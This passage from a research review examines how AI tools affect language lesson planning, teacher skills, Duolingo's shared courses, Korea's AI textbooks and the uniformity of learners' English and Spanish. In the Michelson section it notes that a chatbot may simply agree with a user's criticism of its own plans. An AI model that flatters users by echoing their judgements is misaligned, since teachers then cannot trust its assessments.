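| 4 | An instruction to address several national standards | 19.6 |
| 5 | A checklist of the criteria | 21.6 |

More detailed prompts did not reliably help. The best and worst averages differed by only two points, and the differences between individual prompts were small enough to be due to chance. The template may even have done some harm by calling the warm-up a "hook". GPT-4 repeatedly responded with something for pupils to watch, such as a video of a Costa Rican restaurant, instead of something that got them talking.

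Chance affected the plans' scores more than the wording of the prompt did. Plans from the first prompt scored from 16 to 23, so two teachers who typed the same request could have received a good plan and a poor one. This variation counts somewhat against the idea that AI will make every lesson identical.

However, the plans tended to lack the same things. Only 5 of the 50 connected the language to its culture, and all five were among the ten plans from the last prompt, which had explicitly asked for this. Many plans also resembled the audio-lingual method, an older approach in which learners repeat and memorise scripted dialogues. Dornburg and Davin suspect that this came from outdated teaching materials in GPT-4's training text.

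Dornburg and Davin did not score any plans by human teachers, so their test cannot show that GPT-4 was worse than teachers. They point out that trainee teachers also find the cultural part of lesson planning difficult. Their criteria recorded whether a plan included a feature, not how good that feature was. Clare could also have replied to a weak plan and asked for more interaction, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

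### Newer models and better prompts

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write maths problems and comments on school essays. They compared these with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. They did not test lesson plans or language teaching.

Calculation made up 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models'. Almost none of the models' problems required pupils to find the mistake in someone's reasoning. In feedback on essays, 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models' contained direct corrections, and the models' comments included fewer questions. The essay result is more relevant to language classes, because pupils who mostly receive corrections get less practice in fixing their own errors.

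Tan and colleagues then told the models to produce 20 different answers at a time. By one measure, Gemini's maths problems became as varied as the human-written ones. But across the models, 64% of the problems were still calculation problems, and the variety came largely from new numbers and wording.

The 64% is probably a fairer figure than the 81%, because curriculum writers plan their problems as a set, while the models at first wrote each problem without seeing the others. The curriculum was also highly regarded, and an ordinary teacher's own worksheet might contain just as much calculation as the models' problems.

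In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 90 AI-generated lesson plans for 13- to 14-year-olds in maths, science and history. A third came from GPT-4 and the rest from MagicSchool and SchoolAI, two planning tools with over a million users each. In most plans, the teacher explained and the pupils repeated facts or answered questions. Pupils rarely set their own goals, and discussions tended to end once they had got the class interested. When prompting for lesson plans, asking for a particular quality seems to work better than asking for variety.

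The researchers then built their own generator, also on GPT-4, with instructions that explained what it means for pupils to take charge of their learning. Its plans scored significantly higher on this in all three subjects. For example, they let pupils choose topics and assess each other's work. However, the researchers scored the plans against the same ideas they had put into the instructions. The higher scores show that GPT-4 can follow such instructions, but nobody taught the lessons to find out whether pupils took more initiative.

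Dornburg and Davin's finding on culture fits this pattern, since GPT-4 included culture in its lesson plans only when they asked for it. A teacher therefore gets a better plan if she knows what is missing from the first one. Experienced teachers often know this, but a teacher in her first month may not.

Education Week (2025) reports an analysis of 310 AI-written lesson plans with 2,230 activities. Pupils had to remember information in 45% of the activities and evaluate it in 2%. That might be a poor balance in a history lesson, but it is not necessarily a fault in a language lesson. A beginner in Spanish has thousands of words to remember, and recalling them is good practice, as Karpicke and Roediger's experiment showed.

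### Materials for a French class

In *Generative AI for L2 Materials*, Michelson (2026), who directs a university's French courses in Texas and trains new teachers, describes trying several tools. Twee, an app for language teachers, wrote her a dialogue about health for intermediate learners. One speaker greets a friend with "Salut, Paul!" and the conversation turns to the "psychosocial impact" of something on their well-being, which is not how friends talk.

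Another app, QuestionWell, wrote ten comprehension questions about a French article on organic fast food. Seven tested only whether students could remember or understand facts, and none was about why the writer had chosen particular words. Michelson also cites a study of AI-written listening questions for learners of Korean. Raters judged them about as good as human-written ones overall, but test-takers could answer more than half from general knowledge, without understanding the recording.

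Michelson then asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, for two lessons on the French conditional with technology as the theme. The first was mostly controlled grammar practice. The second used a real French text, but only for a comprehension check and a comparison with students' own habits. When she complained that the plans perpetuated the status quo and asked whether ChatGPT could see the problems, it gave a detailed critique. It pointed out that the lessons neglected how French speakers disagree politely or choose between *tu* and *vous*, and left out French views on data privacy.

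The model could evidently produce better teaching ideas than those in its first answer. But Michelson had already told it that the plans were bad, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. It might have criticized an excellent plan just as much. The critique is therefore useful to a teacher looking for ideas but weak evidence about the quality of the original lessons.

Michelson's judgement also depends on her view of teaching, which emphasises culture and the close study of real texts. DeKeyser would probably object less to a lesson full of controlled practice. If he is right, some of the methods AI tools preserve are worth keeping. A wide range of methods would still be useful, because researchers disagree about which work best and teachers can learn from each other's experiments only if they try different things.

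### Planning separated from teaching

Teachers who plan their own lessons have to decide what their pupils cannot yet do and guess where they will go wrong. A Spanish teacher who expects pupils to say *yo gusta* for "I like" can prepare examples with *me gusta* and be ready when the mistake comes up. Teachers who use a ready-made AI plan can skip this thinking, and after some years they may no longer be good at it, a loss known as deskilling.

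The argument that workers lose skill when someone else does the planning comes from studies of factories and offices. Michael Apple and Susan Jungck applied it to schools in *You Don't Have to Be a Teacher to Teach This Unit* (1990), a study of teachers who used a ready-made unit about computers. Tan and colleagues cite them and make the same argument about AI. They fear that teachers will have fewer chances to develop their judgement, and that people will come to see teaching as whatever the software can do.

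Critics made similar complaints about language textbooks, but in *The Textbook as Agent of Change* (1994), Tom Hutchinson and Eunice Torres argued that a good textbook can help teachers adopt a new method by giving them a structure and showing what the method looks like in practice.

Textbooks have also long standardised lessons. Where every school in a country uses the same coursebook, thousands of classes already do the same exercises. GPT-4's plans for one Spanish lesson varied more than that, so AI might add variety in those schools. Michelson herself describes teaching grammar out of context, and culture separately from language, as established habits that AI tools continue.

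Aila is an AI planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons for schools in England. According to Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, the tool searches Oak's collection for similar lessons and shows them to the teacher. This could make lessons more alike, but they would at least resemble lessons that Oak chose to publish.

AI takes over more of the planning than a textbook does, because a chatbot will also adapt the material to the class. *ConnectED* (2026), a paper about a planning system for Vietnamese schools, reports that the system cut preparation time for a 45-minute lesson from three or four hours to 15 or 20 minutes. Teachers spent most of the remaining time reviewing and approving what the system had written. Reviewing a plan well takes judgement, but it gives teachers little practice in building a lesson.

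### Whether teachers can still plan alone

Researchers do not seem to have followed teachers through a year or more of AI use and then tested how well they plan without it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review, found few rigorous studies of AI in education, and very few of those were about teachers.

The closest test of how AI lesson planning affects teachers' skills is *Effects of Gen AI in Enhancing Pre-service Teachers' Instructional Design Competency* (Zhang, Peng and Zhang, 2025), which randomly assigned 30 trainee chemistry teachers in Shanghai to two groups. Both groups planned a lesson without AI in the first week. In the second week, only one group planned with an AI tool. In the third, both groups planned a new lesson without AI. Experts marked all the plans.

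In the second week, the trainees in the AI group scored 76.4 and the other trainees scored 63.3. A week later, without AI, the scores were 74.6 and 66.3. The AI group was still well ahead, whereas deskilling would have put it behind.

This result needs some caution. The groups were reportedly equal at the start, but with only 15 people in each, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The reported statistic implies a gap of almost 0.6 SD in the first week. If the AI group was ahead, that would explain about half of its lead in the third week. The trainees also used AI for only one lesson, so they had little chance to become dependent on it. They may simply have learned from a good example, much as a learner can from a corrected paragraph.

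Using AI seems to improve some parts of lesson planning at the expense of others. In *Analyzing the effect of ChatGPT on lesson plan development*, trainee teachers of Filipino who used ChatGPT wrote better-organised plans that covered more content, while those who worked without it got higher marks for creativity. This fits the idea that AI makes lessons more competent and more alike, but it does not show how well either group could plan lessons afterwards.

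Guo and Chen (2026), in *Incorporating Generative AI in Foreign Language Teaching Preparation*, interviewed 13 university language teachers in central China after four weeks of training with ChatGPT. Ten said ChatGPT helped them design courses, and ten said it made them more efficient. One teacher found its advice on teaching complex grammar superficial, another called its speaking activities formulaic, and a teacher of Japanese noticed mistakes in its polite forms.

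Two of the 13 teachers feared becoming too reliant on AI or losing their abilities. One of them had started thinking through each lesson alone and using ChatGPT only to check her ideas. The study had no comparison group and did not measure lesson quality. It also used GPT-3.5, which was already several years old, so some of the complaints may no longer apply. The teachers' fears are a reason to test for deskilling, but not evidence that it has happened.

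### How much time teachers save

Defenders of AI planning point out that teachers are short of time, and that an hour saved on worksheets could go to learners. There is good evidence that AI saves some time. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers at 68 schools in England. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that helped pay for the trial, teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week preparing lessons, compared with 82 minutes for those who avoided AI. A panel that did not know which materials came from which group saw no difference in quality.

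The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports the foundation's later trial of Aila with 464 primary teachers. Teachers who used Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on planning, while the others, who could use different AI tools, spent about three hours and 20 minutes. The quality of the materials was again no worse.

According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers saved 24% of their planning time, although they used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. Even if Aila had cut the planning time for those lessons to zero, they would normally have had to take more than three times as long to plan as the average lesson to account for the saving. This is possible, because Aila plans lessons from scratch and teachers often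 reuse old ones. But the teachers recorded their own time and knew whether they were in the group using Aila, which may have exaggerated the saving.

Teachers' low use of AI planning tools is also a reason to doubt that they are about to lose their skills. A language teacher who prepares 7% of her lessons with AI still gets plenty of practice planning the rest. Use of both tools fell during the trials, and fewer than one in five teachers using Aila felt that it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Many adapted its plans before using them.

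It is less clear that learners benefit from the time saved. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports a poll in which half of teachers said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload. Teachers whose hours stayed the same may have spent the saved time on pupils or on other paperwork. The 25 minutes a week that the science teachers saved is 50 seconds per pupil in a class of 30, though a teacher could spend it all helping two pupils who were stuck.

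Some planning work teaches teachers little. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that teachers in India saved about two hours a week on average with an AI planning tool. They had been writing out plans by hand in a format the authorities required, and AI could produce these plans with few changes needed. Teachers who hand over such paperwork still get the useful practice, as students in a writing class do when they hand over the search for sources.

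### Whether beginners gain or lose most

New teachers may have the most to gain, since their first lessons are often poor. In the Aila trial, teachers who were new to the profession or less confident about their subject benefited most. A beginner who starts with a sensible plan can concentrate on managing the class.

The effect on pupils is less encouraging. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial that Alp Sungu and colleagues ran with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in spring 2025, half of the teachers, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that knew the national curriculum. They used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

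Pupils whose teachers had the AI assistant found lessons somewhat less enjoyable and interesting than other pupils did. Average exam results did not change, but pupils of weaker teachers did worse when those teachers had the assistant. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat AI material as a first draft while weak ones use it unchanged, and that uniform material without a teacher's personal style is boring. The researchers could not check either idea because they did not observe lessons or read the materials.

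The trial used pupils' earlier marks to identify weaker teachers. Some of these may have been good teachers with struggling classes, and AI material aimed at the average pupil might have been too hard for those classes. The comparison teachers could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of schools providing an extra AI assistant, not the effect of teachers giving up AI.

In another study, *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025), pupils whose lessons followed ChatGPT's plans did about as well on a 25-question test as those whose teachers had written the plans. The paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective, but a small study that finds no significant difference cannot establish that.

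None of these trials was about language lessons, and the time savings and pupils' results were measured in different groups of teachers. A tool could easily save a new teacher an hour and also make her lesson duller. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a trial in colleges in England, due to run from February to May 2027, that will measure planning time and the quality of lesson materials. It includes English teachers, but their students are retaking a school exam. The trial will not test whether teachers can still plan alone.

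Many trainee teachers already use AI to plan lessons while they are still learning how to plan. *From Prompts to Practice* surveyed 103 trainees and found that about three-quarters had used chatbots for lesson planning during school placements. Only 13% of those invited responded, and keen users were probably more likely to do so. Michelson sees a particular difficulty for trainees, who need to know modern teaching methods to get good materials out of AI but may use it before they have learned any.

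She advises new language teachers not to have AI write texts, whole lesson plans or full sets of reading questions. But she recommends it for marking grids and alternative versions of an exam, where the teacher has already decided what to assess. In *Teaching Teachers in the Age of AI*, a teacher educator with similar worries describes having trainees use AI feedback as one of several checks on their planning. Clare could do the same by sketching her restaurant lesson first and then asking the chatbot what her pupils are likely to get wrong.

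## Uniform courses and uniform language

Teachers can rewrite a lesson plan they find dull, but they have less say when a company has built the whole course or a ministry has chosen the software for every school. Language could also become more uniform if the same few models teach learners everywhere the same kind of English or Spanish and correct their essays to match it.

### One course for speakers of 28 languages

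The language-learning company Duolingo is a clear example of making a course once and using it many times. In April 2025 it announced 148 new courses, more than doubling its catalogue (Duolingo, 2025). Its first 100 courses had taken about 12 years.

In the method Duolingo calls "shared content", staff create a base course and then adapt it for speakers of dozens of languages. *Machine Translation in Action* gives the example of using AI to turn a French course for English speakers into one for Mandarin speakers. The French sentences can stay the same, while the translations and hints change from English to Mandarin. Duolingo used this method to offer seven languages, including Spanish, French and Japanese, to speakers of all 28 languages its app supports. Excluding courses that teach learners their own language, that makes 189 combinations, possibly from as few as seven base courses.

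This gave many learners more choice. Many speakers of Asian languages such as Thai and Tamil could previously learn only English on Duolingo. A Tamil speaker can now learn Italian there, though probably through much the same course as everyone else.

People find different things hard depending on their first language. In an older post about course design, Duolingo explained that its designers planned for this. English speakers learning Spanish struggle with *me gusta la tele* ("I like TV"), which literally means something like "TV is pleasing to me", so the designers would teach it fairly late and give it plenty of lessons. An Italian speaker says *mi piace la TV*, which works the same way, and would find those lessons tedious. A Mandarin speaker, whose own verbs have no endings, needs more practice with Spanish verb endings than either of them. If Duolingo only translated the base course,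 all three would get the same lessons in the same order. The company said in its announcement that it customises each version, but not whether it changes anything besides the translations. The app chooses exercises to suit each learner, but only from those in the course.

Duolingo also uses AI to write the material. The older post describes people writing the sentences and software turning them into exercises. Duolingo later described a fixed prompt with blanks for the language and the word to teach, and rules such as a 75-character limit. The same template produces exercises of the same form in every course. *How we used AI to speed up content production by 5X* (Cheong, 2025) describes a further step, in which separate parts of a system generate sentences, check each for grammar, sense and difficulty, and pick the ones to use. Writing the sentences by hand had taken around 600 hours per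 course.

The system once produced an entire French course without the French words for "and" or "or". The fault was visible only in the course as a whole, because many good French sentences contain neither word and each sentence could have passed its own checks. Duolingo had so far launched fully automated sentences only in Spanish courses, so learners probably never saw the French course. Missing conjunctions are easy to spot once someone looks, but it would be harder to notice that a base course never taught people how to disagree politely, and every version of that course would have the same gap.

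### What happened after the expansion

Shortly before the launch, Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, said the company would become "AI-first" and stop hiring contractors for work that AI could do. Fortune (2025) reported that critics filled the comments on its TikTok and Instagram posts. A company spokesperson replied that people direct the creation of all its AI content.

Michael Trucano, an education specialist at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Toczauer in *Is Duolingo's AI-First Course Expansion the Future of EdTech* that AI can easily produce a flood of poor material. He also said that materials from one place and language carry assumptions that translation does not remove. His second point was about education companies in general, but it applies to shared courses. For example, a French lesson written for Americans might explain how tipping in Paris differs from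 tipping at home, which would confuse a learner in Japan, where people rarely tip.

*How Duolingo's reaction to artificial intelligence illustrates the technology's double-edged potential* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some paying users also threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and that by April 2026 Duolingo's share price had fallen 80% from its May 2025 peak. Investors had other reasons to sell, since general chatbots now compete with Duolingo and the company had forecast lower profits. Growth in daily users also slowed during 2025, which the company's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) attributes partly to its size and partly to having pushed ads and subscriptions too hard.

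Growth has since recovered. Duolingo's daily users rose 29% year on year to 64.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), although the company had expected growth of about 20% for the year. The AI content did not drive learners away in large numbers, whatever they thought of it.

Course production has also sped up. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026) reports 20,500 new course units in three months, compared with 7,100 per quarter in 2025 and 1,800 in 2024. Courses in nine languages now go up to B2, the fourth of the six levels on the European scale. Duolingo can also change many courses at once, so both good corrections and bad decisions reach learners quickly.

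None of these figures measures how well the shared courses teach. Duolingo says that faster changes have improved engagement among new users, but people can enjoy an app without learning much from it. The company has added a check at the end of each unit to see whether learners have mastered it. It could use the results to compare, for example, Italian speakers on a shared Spanish course with Italian speakers on one designed for them, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

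### South Korea's AI textbooks

Governments can standardise courses by law. South Korea planned to introduce AI digital textbooks in March 2025 for four year groups, the youngest aged about eight, with English among the first subjects. According to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, the software would track each pupil's performance and adjust the pace and difficulty, and every school would have it by 2028.

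The state wanted all schools to use AI textbooks, but it never planned a single national course. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Postpones Full Introduction of AI Textbooks by One Year* reports that officials approved 76 titles from 12 applicants. The textbooks' legal status mattered because every school must adopt official textbooks, which the state pays for, whereas head teachers decide whether to use other teaching materials.

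Opposition politicians objected that nobody had shown the textbooks to be effective, and the ministry let schools choose whether to use them during the first term. On 4 August 2025, after one four-month term, the National Assembly removed the textbooks' official status, as The Star reports in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). State funding for them also ended. Asia Business Daily predicted in *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* that the rate of use would fall to 2–3%. Privacy International reports in *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* that the share of schools using them fell from 37% to under 20%, and that the programme had cost over 1.2 trillion won (£650 million) in public money.

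State auditors found that even in schools that had adopted the textbooks, the average usage rate was 8.1%, counting only use on more than ten days, and 60% of pupils had never logged in. They criticised the ministry for skipping a pilot and not consulting teachers, parents or pupils, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*. Lee Bohm, a former adviser to Seoul's education office, told Rest of World (republished by Scroll.in) that schools should have tried AI in homework or practice before bringing it into lessons.

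Financial News (2025) reports a survey in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, compared with fewer than half of those who did not use them. But a textbook association and a publisher ran the survey, and teachers who found the textbooks useless had probably stopped using them.

Two publishers, Chunjae and YBM, sued over the decision to let schools choose whether to adopt AI digital textbooks, and a Seoul court dismissed the case in July 2026, according to Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026). In November, the Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that education technology companies had laid off developers and were cutting hiring and investment.

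Too few pupils used the textbooks for the programme to show much about whether AI makes English lessons more alike. It better supports the conclusion that a government cannot standardise lessons just by approving software, because teachers and pupils can choose not to use it. Duolingo's learners chose the app themselves, and far more of them use it.

### Which English and whose Spanish

Languages differ from place to place, so a course or a chatbot has to use at least one regional variety. In Madrid, someone might ask a group of friends *¿cogéis el autobús?* ("are you taking the bus?"). In Mexico City, where *coger* is a vulgar word for having sex, the same question is *¿toman el autobús?* A learner who knows only one variety can be puzzled or embarrassed.

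Unless someone asks for another variety, models usually write standard American English because it is the most common in their training text. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. The replies kept far more features of American English than of these varieties. Even messages with British spelling usually got replies with American spelling.

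Fleisig and colleagues also had native speakers rate the replies. The raters judged GPT-3.5's replies to the less prestigious varieties to be more condescending and stereotyped than its replies to standard American and British English. GPT-4 understood the messages better, but its replies were more stereotyped when the researchers asked it to imitate the writer's variety.

These models are now old, and the study did not have them teach or correct anyone. The result still matters for learners who will use English mainly with other Africans or Asians. A chatbot could "correct" a learner in Lagos for using a phrase that all her future colleagues use.

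The evidence on Spanish is less direct. In *It's the Same but Not the Same* (2025), Marina Mayor-Rocher and colleagues gave nine models a multiple-choice test on seven regional varieties. Every model identified the Spanish of Spain best, although most native speakers live in Latin America. Only GPT-4o could handle the differences between regions. A model can write in a different variety from the one it recognises best, so this test does not show which Spanish Clare's pupils would get if she did not specify one.

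Learners of smaller languages may have a bigger problem. Eric Jackson, who teaches language technology at the University of Arizona, told Osmonbekov that most languages are probably under-represented in training data, so a chatbot might teach French more accurately than Estonian. Kells and Yan (2025) point out in *Exploring Materials Creation with ChatGPT for a Multilingual Professional Development Workshop* that ChatGPT typically draws on English-language content for such languages.

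Kells and Yan, who train language teachers at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT for beginners' lessons in 23 languages. It wrote one Italian lesson on greetings and a list of phrases to swap in for the other 22. This resembles Duolingo's shared content on a small scale. When they told it this was "too lazy", it suggested a different activity for each language.

Some of the new variety looks like stereotyping. Learners of Italian would match words to pictures of cats and apples, while learners of Zulu would label traditional clothing. Kells and Yan eventually asked for lessons on the weather in every language, written first in English so that they could check them, and then translated. This made sense for their workshop, where teachers of different languages needed a common topic to discuss. But a teacher who plans this way for her own pupils may get a lesson built around English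 rather than the language she teaches.

### Drifting away from the learner's level

A tutor should also adjust its language to each learner. In Krashen's view, learners need sentences slightly above their current level, so an advanced learner needs much harder ones than a beginner. If a model gradually slips back to its usual style, learners at every level end up with similar text.

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested whether this happens. They had four small open models, which anyone can download and run, each play both the tutor and the student. They instructed the tutor once, at the start, to write for a beginner, an intermediate learner or an advanced one. Each model held 30 nine-turn conversations at each level, 360 in total. The researchers then measured how difficult the tutor's messages were, mainly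 from the length of the words and sentences.

The instruction worked at first, and the tutors wrote the easiest Spanish for beginners and the hardest for advanced learners. As the conversations went on, the messages became longer and harder, and the differences between the levels shrank. The researchers call this "alignment drift". Nine turns take only a few minutes, so a beginner who practises for half an hour might spend most of it with text that is too difficult.

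Advanced learners may instead get messages that are too easy. By one readability formula, even the messages for advanced learners were on average easy enough for Spanish schoolchildren. The researchers warn that such formulas were designed for longer texts and may not suit short messages.

The simulated student is the study's main weakness. The researchers told it that it was learning Spanish but not at what level, so a supposed beginner could write fluently, and the tutor may have adapted to that. A real beginner who writes *yo querer café* ("I to want coffee") keeps reminding the tutor to use simple language. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan doubt that human students would change the results much, because models also stray from their instructions in long conversations with people. The models they tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned),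 and today's leading models probably follow instructions much better.

There is some evidence of the problem in real lessons, since the Georgian teacher had to step in when Copilot's English was too advanced for the students. An app could use a second program to check the chatbot's language instead of relying on a single instruction. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan cite work by Tyen and colleagues in which such a program picks, from several possible replies, the one that best suits the learner's level. A learner using an ordinary chatbot can remind it of her level every few minutes.

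### Essays that become alike

Learners' writing is supposed to converge in some ways, as when a class that writes "people depends of" in September writes "people depend on" by June. Critics worry about a different kind of convergence, in which learners from different places start to make the same points in the same style.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write short texts in English about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, including to Indian participants.

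The researchers then trained a program to tell from a text whether an Indian or an American had written it. The program was right about 91% of the time when people had written alone and about 84% when they had used the suggestions. Indians' writing moved towards the American style more than Americans' writing moved towards the Indian style. The seven-point drop is modest, but it came from a single session in which people could ignore every suggestion.

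*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, compares the range of ideas across argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, while those written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's sentences, and the writers' own sentences were as varied as in the essays written alone. If that holds for learners, their essays would become varied again when they write without AI. But the experiment was too short to show what happens to someone who reads and accepts AI sentences for years.

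In the largest comparison, Moon and colleagues studied 2,200 college admissions essays, comparing human essays with ones GPT-4 wrote itself. Hossain (2026) summarises the work in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*. Each additional human essay widened the range of ideas in the collection two to eight times as much as each additional GPT-4 essay, even after the researchers adjusted the prompts and settings.

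That result applies most directly to students who have AI write the whole essay, and there may not be many of them. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and classed only 4.5% as dependent on AI for their writing. But the students reported their own use, and they may not want to admit that AI writes their essays.

None of these studies took place in a language class. The Indian participants could already describe a festival in English, and the admissions essays were not language coursework. Intermediate learners might accept more suggestions because they know fewer words. Their unaided essays may also be fairly uniform already, since students who have learned the same 1,500 words from the same book have a limited range of things they can write.

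So far, the evidence on uniform language from language classes is mostly comments from students. Ben, in the Taiwanese writing course, thought ChatGPT was diluting his voice, and some of Huang and Chen's learners of Chinese worried about writing formulaically. Huang and Chen's data could provide a better test. Both of their classes wrote a final essay without AI, so researchers could measure whether the essays from the ChatGPT class resembled each other more than those from the other class.

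### Coursebooks, exams and asking for another variety

Defenders of AI can reply that coursebooks already standardise both language and lessons. Most teach one variety, and pupils who use another may lose marks. Duolingo taught Brazilian Portuguese to learners around the world long before it used LLMs.

This reply is fair to the extent that AI replaces a coursebook. It is weaker for exams, because the main ones allow some variation. IELTS accepts both British and American spelling, and the DELE, Spain's official exam for foreign learners, accepts established Latin American varieties. A publisher's choice of variety is also easy to see. A coursebook may have "American English" on its cover, and a ministry can choose a different book. A chatbot does not usually state which variety it is using, so a learner may not know there was a choice.

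The other reply is that a model can supply many varieties on request. Kells and Yan's list named Brazilian and Portuguese separately, and for "What's your name?" ChatGPT correctly gave *Como você se chama?* for Brazil and *Como te chamas?* for Portugal. A learner moving to Buenos Aires can ask for Argentine Spanish and will probably get something useful, though Mayor-Rocher and colleagues' results suggest that some models would do this badly.

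There is little evidence that learners ask chatbots for a particular variety. Kells and Yan did, but they are teacher trainers. The Czech learners of English did better after a short lesson on how to instruct a chatbot, which suggests that their own instructions had left something out. Nobody seems to have counted how often learners ask for a variety, although chatbot companies could do so from their logs.

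Beginners are the least likely to ask for a regional variety, because someone who doesn't know that Argentines say *vos* instead of *tú* has no reason to request it. A teacher can ask on their behalf. Clare could tell the chatbot to play a waiter from Seville one week and one from Bogotá the next, and her pupils would hear both varieties without having to know that they exist.
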